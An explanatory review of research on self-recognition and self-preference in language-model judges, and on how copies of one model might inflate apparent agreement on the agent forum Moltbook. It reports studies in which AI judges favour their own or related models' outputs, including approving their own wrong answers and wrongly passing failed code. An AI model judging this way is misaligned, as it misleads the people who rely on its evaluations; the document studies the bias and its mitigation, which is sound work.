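# Self-preference among copies of one language model and apparent agreement in agent communities

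## Self-recognition, self-preference and apparent agreement

Self-preference is the tendency of a large language model to rate its own writing above equally good writing from other sources. Researchers first noticed it in benchmarks where a model grades answers from several models, including itself. It could also matter in agent communities, online forums whose members are AI programs that act for their owners. Many accounts in such a forum may run on the same model. If copies of that model favour one another's writing, their votes, citations and repetitions could make an opinion look more widely held than it is.

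Suppose a hundred accounts upvote a post about the sacredness of memory, and seventy of them run on the same model. A reader who sees only the total will probably take it for a hundred separate opinions. But the model may approve of such posts wherever they appear, in which case the seventy votes are close to one opinion counted seventy times. Perhaps a copy of the model wrote the post, and the other copies liked the prose. The post may have been at the top of the page, where everybody saw it. Or some of the voters may have had no inclination to talk about memory until they read earlier posts about it.

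Statistics has a standard correction for correlated votes. If every pair among *n* votes has the same correlation ρ, their average is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. For illustration, seventy votes are worth about nine independent votes at a correlation of 0.1 and about two at 0.5. The formula discounts the total but does not show why the votes are correlated. The reason matters a good deal for judging whether the community changed what its members write or merely displayed it.

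### Definitions

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines *self-recognition* as a model's ability to tell text that it wrote from text by other models or by people, and *self-preference* as its tendency to favour its own text. "Self" here means only that the same underlying model produced the text and judges it. The definitions leave open whether the model has any notion of itself.

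Self-recognition and self-preference can each exist without the other. A model trained towards short summaries may prefer them, and so pick its own, while doing no better than chance at identifying which one it wrote. Another model may reliably recognize its own phrasing without rating it higher.

In the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, the same model writes and judges under different prompts, so it can behave differently in the two roles. A *copy* here is likewise another running instance of the same model, perhaps with different instructions or memory. A *model family* is all the models from one developer that share a line of training, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. A *judge* is any model asked to score or compare texts.

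The definition of self-preference requires that the outputs being compared be equally good, because a strong model that prefers its own summaries to those of a weak one may be right. Where a question has a checkable answer, researchers can isolate *undeserved self-preference*, in which a judge chooses its own answer even though the other is better. Much of what agents post, such as a post about the sacredness of memory, cannot be checked this way.

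### How researchers measure recognition and preference

Panickssery and colleagues had three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, summarize a thousand news articles from each of two collections. The models then judged these summaries alongside summaries written by people.

In the pairwise format, the judge sees two summaries of one article, its own and one from a source it isn't told. The researchers test preference by asking which summary is better, and recognition by asking which one the judge wrote. They use the probability the model gives each option, rather than just its answer, and rescale the two probabilities to sum to one.

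Judges also have a position bias, favouring either the first or the second text regardless of content. So the researchers asked every question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. A judge that always gives the first text 0.8 will give its own summary 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5, or no preference. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. An alternative is to discard every pair on which the judge reversed its choice, but for Llama 2 that leaves about a ninth of the data.

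Pairwise scores can reveal a model's lean towards its own work even when no human has rated the texts. Suppose two models, A and B, judge the same pairs of summaries, and each pair contains one summary by each model. If both judges applied the same standard, the share of pairs in which A prefers its own summary and the share in which B prefers its own would add up to one. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above one for every pair of models. At least one judge in each pair therefore leans towards its own work relative to the other's standard, though we can't tell from the sum alone whether this is bias or an honest difference in taste.

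In the single-text format, the judge sees one summary and either answers yes or no when asked whether it wrote the summary, or rates the summary from one to five. The researchers weight the five possible ratings by the probabilities the model assigns to them. They then divide the score for the judge's own text by the sum of its scores for that text and a rival's, which puts the result on the same scale as the pairwise score. The division guards against a judge that gives the same yes or no answer to nearly every summary.

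Voting in a forum is more like the single-text format, since the agent reads a post and either upvotes it or moves on. But the forum does not correct for the order of posts. An experimenter can show each pair in both orders, whereas a feed, the list of posts that an agent sees, may put the same popular post near the top for every agent.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Most of the field evidence on agent communities comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents laid out like Reddit. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) gives its public launch date as 28 January 2026. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on them, and vote them up or down. Votes determine a post's score, which the feed can use to rank posts. People may read the site, but it is designed so that only agents can post and vote.

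The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that stays active in the background on the owner's own machine, where it can manage files and use messaging apps. The owner picks the language model that OpenClaw calls on, writes the instructions that give the agent its tasks and persona, and tells it to join Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then takes part. OpenClaw has a scheduler, the "heartbeat", which by default wakes the agent every thirty minutes to work through a checklist. Moltbook comes as a "skill", a text file of instructions, including one to add a check of Moltbook to that list. At each check the agent fetches another file from Moltbook's server and follows its steps in order, which are to look at the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post, and then stop.

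Agents running on quite different models get instructions from the same shared file. Until about 1 March 2026, the file's checklist had no step for voting. The new version instructed agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". Some of the sameness on the site must come from this file, regardless of which models the agents run on.

The number of accounts that share a model is much less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an essay from the site's first days, describes most of the agents as "the same AI", meaning Anthropic's Claude. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and that 89% of those name Claude. Neither source is a census, and the few agents that name their model may differ from the rest. Seventy in a hundred is only a reasonable guess for an example. Moltbook's public data also can't show how many of a particular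 post's voters share a model because, as Price and colleagues note, the data include vote totals but not the voters' identities.

Accounts may share an owner as well as a model. The security firm Wiz traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Yet Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X behind the agent profiles they collected, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two counts cover different dates and sets of accounts, and are hard to reconcile. The conclusion about bot farms looks too confident, because 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and one person can open several.

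Not every post is an agent's own work. An owner can let an agent post about whatever it likes, give it a topic, or hand it finished text. Critics suspect that people wrote many of the posts, according to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026). The number of comments makes it unlikely that people dictated most of them, but a person could still have written any particular famous post.

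Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its co-founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and have since fallen more than tenfold. The site still gets about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents.

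A post about the sacredness of memory would not be unusual there. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found identity and consciousness among the main themes of the first week in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. When Astral Codex Ten covered the site, its second most upvoted post was an agent's complaint about forgetting things. The site also had a submolt for a religion, Crustafarianism. One owner claimed that a single agent had started the religion while the owner slept. Price and colleagues describe the posts about it as religious talk about memory and identity.

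### What a vote count mixes together

*Apparent agreement* is how widely a view seems to be held, judging by posts, votes, citations and repetition. It depends on at least four quantities, each corresponding to a different comparison a researcher could make.

*Prior agreement* is the agreement that copies would show without ever reading one another. One could measure it by asking each of the seventy agents the question about memory separately, with its usual instructions and no access to the forum. Prior agreement can be very high because copies share their training, and a shared instruction file can raise it further. Astral Codex Ten describes sending a Claude agent to Moltbook and finding that its comments were much like all the others. This suggests prior agreement, but the agent wrote its comments while taking part in the forum, so the similarity could also come from imitation.

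*Self-preference in voting* is the extra chance of an upvote that a post gets because a copy of the voter wrote it, compared with an equally good post that expresses the same view but comes from another model or a person. An owner's instructions may weaken the effect by changing how a copy writes. For example, one Moltbook agent, whose owner uses it for prayer reminders, offered an Islamic perspective in reply to a post about moving to a different model. In laboratory studies, model judges seldom evaluate their own writing after instructions have changed it in this way.

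The *effect of ranking* is the extra votes a post gets because of its place in the feed, compared with what it would get if the site showed posts in random order. It benefits any post that gets votes early, whoever wrote it.

*Adoption* is a lasting change in what an agent writes or does after reading others. An upvote is poor evidence of it, because an agent can approve a post and carry on as before. Measuring adoption would require comparing readers with similar agents that never saw the post, some time after it had left the feed. It is also unclear how much a Moltbook agent can retain. De Marzo and colleagues describe agents that draw on context from earlier interactions, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no persistent memory between sessions.

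Agents without memory can still influence later agents through what they leave behind. In June 2026 thousands of agents, each lasting about an hour, found a small public wiki and used it to help one another through a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that simple copying of whatever a page showed reproduces most of the group's structure, including pages that were internally consistent but different from one another. This explanation does not require agents to prefer their own writing. Prior agreement alone would not produce that pattern, since agents that wrote only what they would have written anyway should have filled every page with much the same mixture.

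Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred copies would see the memory post in a randomly ordered feed. Fifty of them would endorse the view if asked alone, and would upvote it in a stranger's post. Because a copy wrote this one, fifty-five upvote it. Early votes then move the post up the feed, so 127 copies see it instead of a hundred, and at the same 55% rate it gets about seventy votes. Fifty of those come from prior agreement, five from self-preference and fifteen from ranking. A model with 70% prior agreement, no self-preference and no help from the feed would produce the same total. Adoption would show later, if some readers went on to write about sacred memory themselves, or upvoted another such post that they would not have upvoted before.

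Only self-preference, ranking and adoption can amplify a view, because prior agreement exists before any agent reads anything. If an owner starts another thousand copies, the number of agreeing accounts will rise and mislead an observer who assumes the accounts are independent, but the view will not have spread through contact between agents.

How much self-preference contributes to apparent agreement depends on what causes it, and there are four main accounts. Models may favour text because they recognise it as their own. They may favour text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, in which case any familiar-sounding post would benefit, whoever wrote it. Most of the measured effect may be judging error, in which a model that gets a question wrong then approves its own wrong answer. Or agents may follow a label and favour whatever they believe comes from their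 own group. On Moltbook, they would need some cue other than the profile, because few profiles name a model.

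## The view that models favour text they recognise as their own

According to the first account, a copy upvotes another copy's post partly because it takes the post for its own work. This requires that the model can recognise its own writing and that recognising it raises the rating it gives. Something else, such as the quality of the text, could explain why a model both recognises and prefers its own text, so the most useful experiments change how well the model recognises its writing and then check whether its ratings change.

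### Training models to recognise their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 and tested it. Before any extra training, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own news summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The other two models did little better than chance at recognising theirs. GPT-4 also showed the strongest preference for its own summaries. When asked which summary was better, it gave its own an average probability of 0.71 on BBC articles and 0.91 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The other two models' averages were between 0.43 and 0.58.

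Three models are too few to establish a relation, so the researchers made more by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrow task. They trained each model on 500 articles to identify which of two summaries it had written, and kept the other 500 for testing. They report an accuracy of over 90% for both models after this training. The paper's detailed scores, which average the models' probabilities, support this for GPT-3.5 (0.90 and 0.96 on the collections it trained on) but not for Llama 2, whose best score was 0.79.

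Preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.97. Much of the gain carried over to the BBC articles, which this version of the model had not trained on.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have moved both scores, for instance by making the models more decisive. To control for this, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They also trained some to answer "1" every time and others to answer at random. All these versions fell on the same line. The researchers concluded that preference tracks recognition whatever the models were trained to do.

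The line has a duller explanation, though. The two questions have nearly the same wording, and both call for the answer "1" or "2". Suppose that a model trained to pick the longer summary keeps picking the longer one whatever the question. Its two scores will then match, without recognition having caused anything. GPT-3.5 trained in this way on the CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference, which is what such a habit would produce. The same could be true of the versions trained on recognition. (Llama 2's scores match less closely.)

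A better test would measure preference in a format different from the one used in training. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. The researchers trained three small open models to recognise their own text, then had them rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of chat answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Most other kinds of training had weaker effects, and Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions.

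The researchers also trained two of the models on false information, so that GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's text as its own and Qwen learned to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model. After this training, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked the larger model's text 0.33 places higher. Getting better at distinguishing styles in general would not have shifted the preference to another model's writing. A habit of choosing whichever text the training had rewarded could still explain the shift, but that habit would have to carry over from choosing between two texts to ranking many.

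Causation might also run the other way, with a model claiming a summary as its own because the summary is good. Panickssery and colleagues checked one version of this, in which fine-tuning had made the models better writers. Judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 against those of the original models, and only 22% of the combinations of judge and collection scored above 0.51. Better writing therefore can't explain the rise in preference. The check doesn't show whether a model without this fine-tuning claims whatever text it thinks is best.

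In their last test, they labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two sources swapped. On the BBC articles, swapping the labels cut GPT-4's preference for its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32, so it favoured the rival's summary when that was labelled as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On the other collection, GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's hardly changed on either. A label naming the model as the source can therefore outweigh the text itself, but not reliably. A model also doesn't need to recognise its own text when a label identifies it, although *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats its own label results as broadly consistent with the recognition account.

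### Disguising the author

None of this shows that a model prefers a particular text because it recognises that text. Panickssery and colleagues suggested testing this by rewording the text so that the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference goes away. Mahbub and Feng (2025) did this with five models in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave its reasoning, and then judged its own answer against another model's. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the correlation between claiming an answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

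The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. In a check on 500 examples, people rated the original and edited versions as equally good. But the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The edits had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers. This is probably the best evidence for the recognition account, because if the synonyms had made the answers worse, they should have affected every judge about equally.

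A heavier disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own style, both recognition and undeserved self-preference increased. The two answers still differed in content, and the judge chose the one it agreed with. On a forum, a copy might also upvote a post for its wording or for its opinion. Only upvotes for wording add to the agreement that copies would show anyway.

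Mahbub and Feng also compared the influence of style and opinion by attaching the judge's reasoning to the rival's choice and the rival's reasoning to the judge's choice. The three larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama 4, became more likely to pick the rival's correct choice when it came with their own reasoning, but the two smaller models did not.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds weaker support. Judges in that study showed more self-preference on outputs they labelled as their own, most clearly in coding. But a judge that labels whatever it rates highly as its own would show the same pattern. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also disputes how much of the measured self-preference is bias, finding that only 10.4% of it exceeds a control baseline.

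### Recognition inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compared the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 8B with the base version, which has only learned to predict text. The base version mostly could not tell its own writing from people's. The chat version could, probably because it learned what its own output looks like during the later training that turned it into an assistant.

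The researchers recorded the chat model's activations on texts that it had correctly claimed or denied writing, and took the average difference between the two groups as a direction in activation space. Adding enough of this direction while the model answered made it claim any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any text. Removing the direction lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it only to the activations for the text being read also changed which texts the model claimed.

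This direction helps cause the model's claims of authorship. The experiments did not test whether it also makes the model rate a text more highly, which is the other half of the account. A further experiment could add the direction to the model's activations as it reads one of two equally good texts, then ask it which is better.

The direction also seems to respond to something broader than one model's style. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, like most chat assistants' writing, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own writing from other models', though it could still tell it from people's. An agent that relied on such a signal would favour posts that sound like an assistant, whichever model wrote them.

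G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next word as it reads. Five models answered the same twenty prompts, and each was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. This remained true when all five wrote as pirates or as scientists. The effect was close to zero in the smallest models they tested, which had about two billion parameters, and largest in those with about seventy billion.

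When a model was asked outright whether someone else had written the start of its reply, its answer depended on a separate mechanism. A model may therefore react to its own text in ways that don't show up when it is asked about authorship. However, low uncertainty is closely related to low perplexity, so this finding fits the familiarity account at least as well.

Anthropic's work on introspection describes another way that a model might recognise its own output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted a random word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also inserted the word's activation pattern before the reply, the model tended to accept the word and make up a reason for it. Inserting the pattern after the reply had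 no similar effect. The model was apparently checking the word against what it had been about to say.

Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. Even reliable ones would not help a model recognise a copy's post, because the model reading it has access only to the words, not to the activations of the copy that wrote them.

A model also can't use place in the conversation to recognise a copy's post, because the post reaches it as outside material, like any other post. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models set their own message apart internally, but "own" there means the text in the model's role, whether or not the model wrote it.

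The remaining cue is the style of the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes self-recognition as attribution without memory that relies on statistical regularities. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that purpose-built classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, so these regularities exist. It is much less clear whether language models use them.

### Choosing the best text instead

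Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no general self-recognition in ten models. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself, an idea borrowed from the security questions a bank might ask to confirm a customer's identity. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

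The models that did well at picking out their own answers were mainly the strong ones. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88% of pairs, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's in only 30%. If both had recognised their own answers, both figures would be above 50%. Instead, the models largely agreed on whose answers to pick, and their order of preference resembled public rankings of ability. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked each model which answer it preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models choose the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it. They suggest that training on human approval leads models to treat "mine" and "best" as the same thing.

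Some of the earlier results fit well with the idea that models claim the best text as their own. In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was the strongest model and the best at recognising itself, while Llama 2, the weakest, could not tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If models claim the best text, recognition and preference would go together because preference leads to the claim, rather than the reverse. Davidson and colleagues also offer more ordinary reasons for the disagreement between the studies, including the earlier study's short, structured summaries and smaller set of models.

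Quality doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3 Opus often began with a partial refusal, and Llama 3 70B with a compliment or enthusiasm. Accuracy was higher where such habits appeared. Claude picked its own answer 82% of the time when the answer had an opening of this sort, and 62% of the time, still above chance, when it had neither an opening nor a refusal.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on one text at a time. Ten models each wrote a hundred short texts and a hundred longer ones. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with those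 two families.

The researchers also asked each model whether it had written a text. Most models usually said no, and several, including GPT-5, almost never claimed one. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty is a bad idea. A denial like that may reflect caution more than a failure to recognise style. Overall accuracy was below the 90% a model would get by always saying no, but that is a harsh standard, since any model that claims a few texts is likely to score lower.

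St. Amand and colleagues explain much of the conflict between these studies. They tested 21 models on summaries, chat answers, safety questions and code, and varied how they presented the texts. When shown two texts side by side, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out their own about 80% of the time or more. When shown one text at a time, most models were close to chance. Text quality was the main confounding factor in every format. Models did very well against weaker models and often did worse than chance against stronger ones.

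To separate recognition from quality, the researchers used each model's score on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same score. Some of the estimates are below, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Two texts side by side | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 75.0% | 51.4% |
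| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Average of all models tested | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Most models therefore have some ability to recognise their own text that quality doesn't explain, and a few have a lot. The correction for quality is rough, because a leaderboard score is a poor measure of the quality of any particular answer, and the researchers did not control for length or correctness. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models were better at recognising their own text in this study, so today's may do better still, although part of that trend is just strong models claiming the best text as their own.

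### Recognising a copy's post in a feed

A pair of summaries is close to the easiest case for a model to recognise its own text. Both were written about the same article under similar instructions, so most differences between them come from their authors. The judge also sees the article and knows that exactly one of the summaries is its own. On Moltbook, an agent reads posts that vary in subject and length, written by models and sometimes by people. It has no second version of a post to compare, usually doesn't know what prompted the post, and has no reason to ask who wrote it.

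The copy that wrote the post may also have different instructions. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B summarise thirty news articles in each of 22 personas, then asked the model, in its default assistant persona, whether it had written the summaries. The average probability of a "yes" was between 0.85 and 0.88 for summaries it had written as the assistant, and near zero for text by people. It was 0.89 for summaries written as a librarian but 0.05 for those written as a pirate.

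Recognition is also not always mutual. In the pirate persona, the model had a 0.97 probability of claiming the dragon's summaries as its own, but in the dragon persona it had only a 0.30 probability of claiming the pirate's. An instruction about voice was enough to make the model deny writing almost all of its own text, though these results come from one model and single-sentence summaries, and the personas are more theatrical than most owners would choose.

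The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much recognition could affect voting. In the single-text test, St. Amand and colleagues gave equal weight to a model's own texts and to other models' texts, so an accuracy of 54% means that the model identifies its own texts as its own about 8 percentage points more often than it does other models' texts. If identifying a post as its own raises a model's chance of upvoting it by *e*, the model's chance of upvoting a copy's post is only 0.08 × *e* higher than its chance of upvoting an equally good post by another model.

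In the earlier example, self-preference added five upvotes among a hundred copies. At 54% accuracy, *e* would have to be about 62 percentage points to produce that increase, which is hard to believe. At Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy of 61.5%, the gap in claims is 23 points and *e* would have to be about 22 points. This is more plausible, and most Moltbook profiles that name a model name Claude. Different personas would narrow the gap in claims. But the calculation leaves out any reaction to familiar text that doesn't lead a model to claim the text as its own, such as the lower uncertainty that G. and Lindsey measured.

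On this view, copies of a model should slightly prefer each other's posts on average, but the strength of the preference should vary. It should be strongest between agents that run on a capable model and write in its default voice, and weak or absent where an owner has given one of them a distinctive persona. Replacing a few words of a post with synonyms should reduce the votes it gets from copies of its author but not from agents on other models. Because a reader can identify the author only by style, Claude agents should favour another model's good imitation of Claude as much as a post that Claude wrote.

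## The view that models favour familiar text, whoever wrote it

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so most of what it writes is text it finds likely. If a model acting as a judge rewards text it finds easy to predict, it will usually favour its own, whether or not it recognises it. On this account, the preference is for familiar text, of which the model's own is only the most common example, so a copy upvotes another copy's post for the same reason it would upvote a person's post written in the same style.

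### Perplexity

As a model reads, it gives each word a probability based on everything before it. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The perplexity of a text of *n* words is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

where *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, and so on. Suppose a model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. If a synonym with a probability of 0.01 replaces the last word, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

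This matters for Mahbub and Feng's synonym test, the best evidence that models favour text they recognise. Swapping in synonyms almost certainly made the judge's own answer less predictable to the judge, as well as harder to recognise. The same edit may have less effect on another model's answer, because the judge already found that wording less likely. That would explain why the edits had little effect when judges compared two other models' answers.

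Perplexity also depends on context. A post about memory is easier to predict for an agent that has just been told to write about memory. A copy that reads the post in a feed, without that prompt, will probably assign it a higher perplexity than the author did.

### Low perplexity and high ratings

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this account in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and people's votes between them. Eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges.

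The researchers first measured each judge's self-preference against the human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges. It may overstate the bias, because people preferred the other answer in only 278 of 2,238 pairs, and some of those votes may have been careless.

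The differences between answers could be small. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 began with a disclaimer that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user. People preferred the plain list, and so did GPT-3.5 when it acted as judge, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the rest of the study covers the other six judges. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in the judge's perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer at different sizes of that difference. Four of the six judges favoured the less surprising answer, the one with lower perplexity, more strongly than the human voters did.

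They also separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. All six judges assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. But at the same difference in perplexity, four of them chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. For those four, self-preference could be just a by-product of a preference for predictable text.

This result is neat but narrow. Only two of the six judges, Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B, showed much self-preference, and the six did not include GPT-4, which showed the most. Wataoka and colleagues added some Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. But the collection had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers could not compare how they rated their own and other text. They also did not change the perplexity of any answer to see whether its rating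 would change.

### Later tests

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a more direct test, in which judges checked outputs against specific requirements. The researchers calculated how many times as often a judge wrongly passed its own failing outputs as those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open models, they divided the outputs into four groups by how predictable they were to the judge.

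If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 within each group. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful. Something besides perplexity therefore seems to affect judgments of code. The evidence isn't strong, because the 95% interval for code runs from 1.10 to 2.61, and the group is wide enough that a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable in it.

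*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) looked at judges comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same perplexity difference, one judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. Explaining this by a familiarity with English that perplexity doesn't capture would require a separate measure of familiarity, because without one the explanation could fit any preference.

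*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed the models' own prose from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 items for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and did this 30 times without writing the story. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

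The same ten models then rated the selections without being told which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

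The researchers count this result against the familiarity account, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. Their argument holds for familiar ideas but is weaker for perplexity, since the sentences were the same for every model and appeared in shuffled order. If the result carries over to forums, copies will not give each other much extra credit for choosing the same subjects, and any preference will come mainly from the wording.

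### Relatives and shared training

Models that share training data or components tend to write alike, so familiarity should lead a judge to favour its relatives too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how predictable judges found answers from their own model family and from others. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for relatives and −1.38 for other models (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated preference for relatives fell by 61%. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference.

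No judge in that study scored its own answers, so self-preference could not have produced the effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) puts the preference for related models at 3.4 to 8.4 points and cites a medical study with lifts of a similar size.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied twelve models that handle both images and text. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 images, and all twelve scored every caption. The researchers adjusted the scores for how generously each judge scored and how well each writer's captions did overall. A positive result means a judge rated a writer's captions higher than the other judges did.

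All twelve models favoured their own captions. Four of them were built on Qwen language models, and when these four judged each other's captions, the judge favoured the writer in nine of the twelve pairings. That was the second-highest count among all 495 groups of four models. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses its training data and the component that links images to text. The researchers presume that shared parts and data cause these preferences. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other, and the researchers could not tell why because they don't know enough about how the companies trained them.

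Evidence that judges favour models from their own family is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, eleven of twelve judges were more likely to wrongly pass failed code from a model in their own family than from one outside it. GPT-5 did so about twelve times as often. But on medical conversations, the Llama and Claude judges were stricter with models from their own families than with other models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own family in answers from three models, after adjusting for human ratings and for assessments by judges outside the family.

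Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, changed style and training data directly. They measured self-preference as the difference, in percentage points, between how often a judge chose its own answer and how often a panel of three other models chose that answer. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, so it is a usable but not especially precise standard.

In one experiment, another model rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. In another experiment, rewriting in a humorous style reduced the self-preference of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4 points to 5.9. The rewriting seems to have changed the content very little, so style explains much of the preference in these cases, though some remained.

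The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. Afterwards their self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. The paper labels its other comparison figures inconsistently, so it's hard to say exactly how much the shared training reduced self-preference. The two models probably came to write more alike, so each favoured its own answers less.

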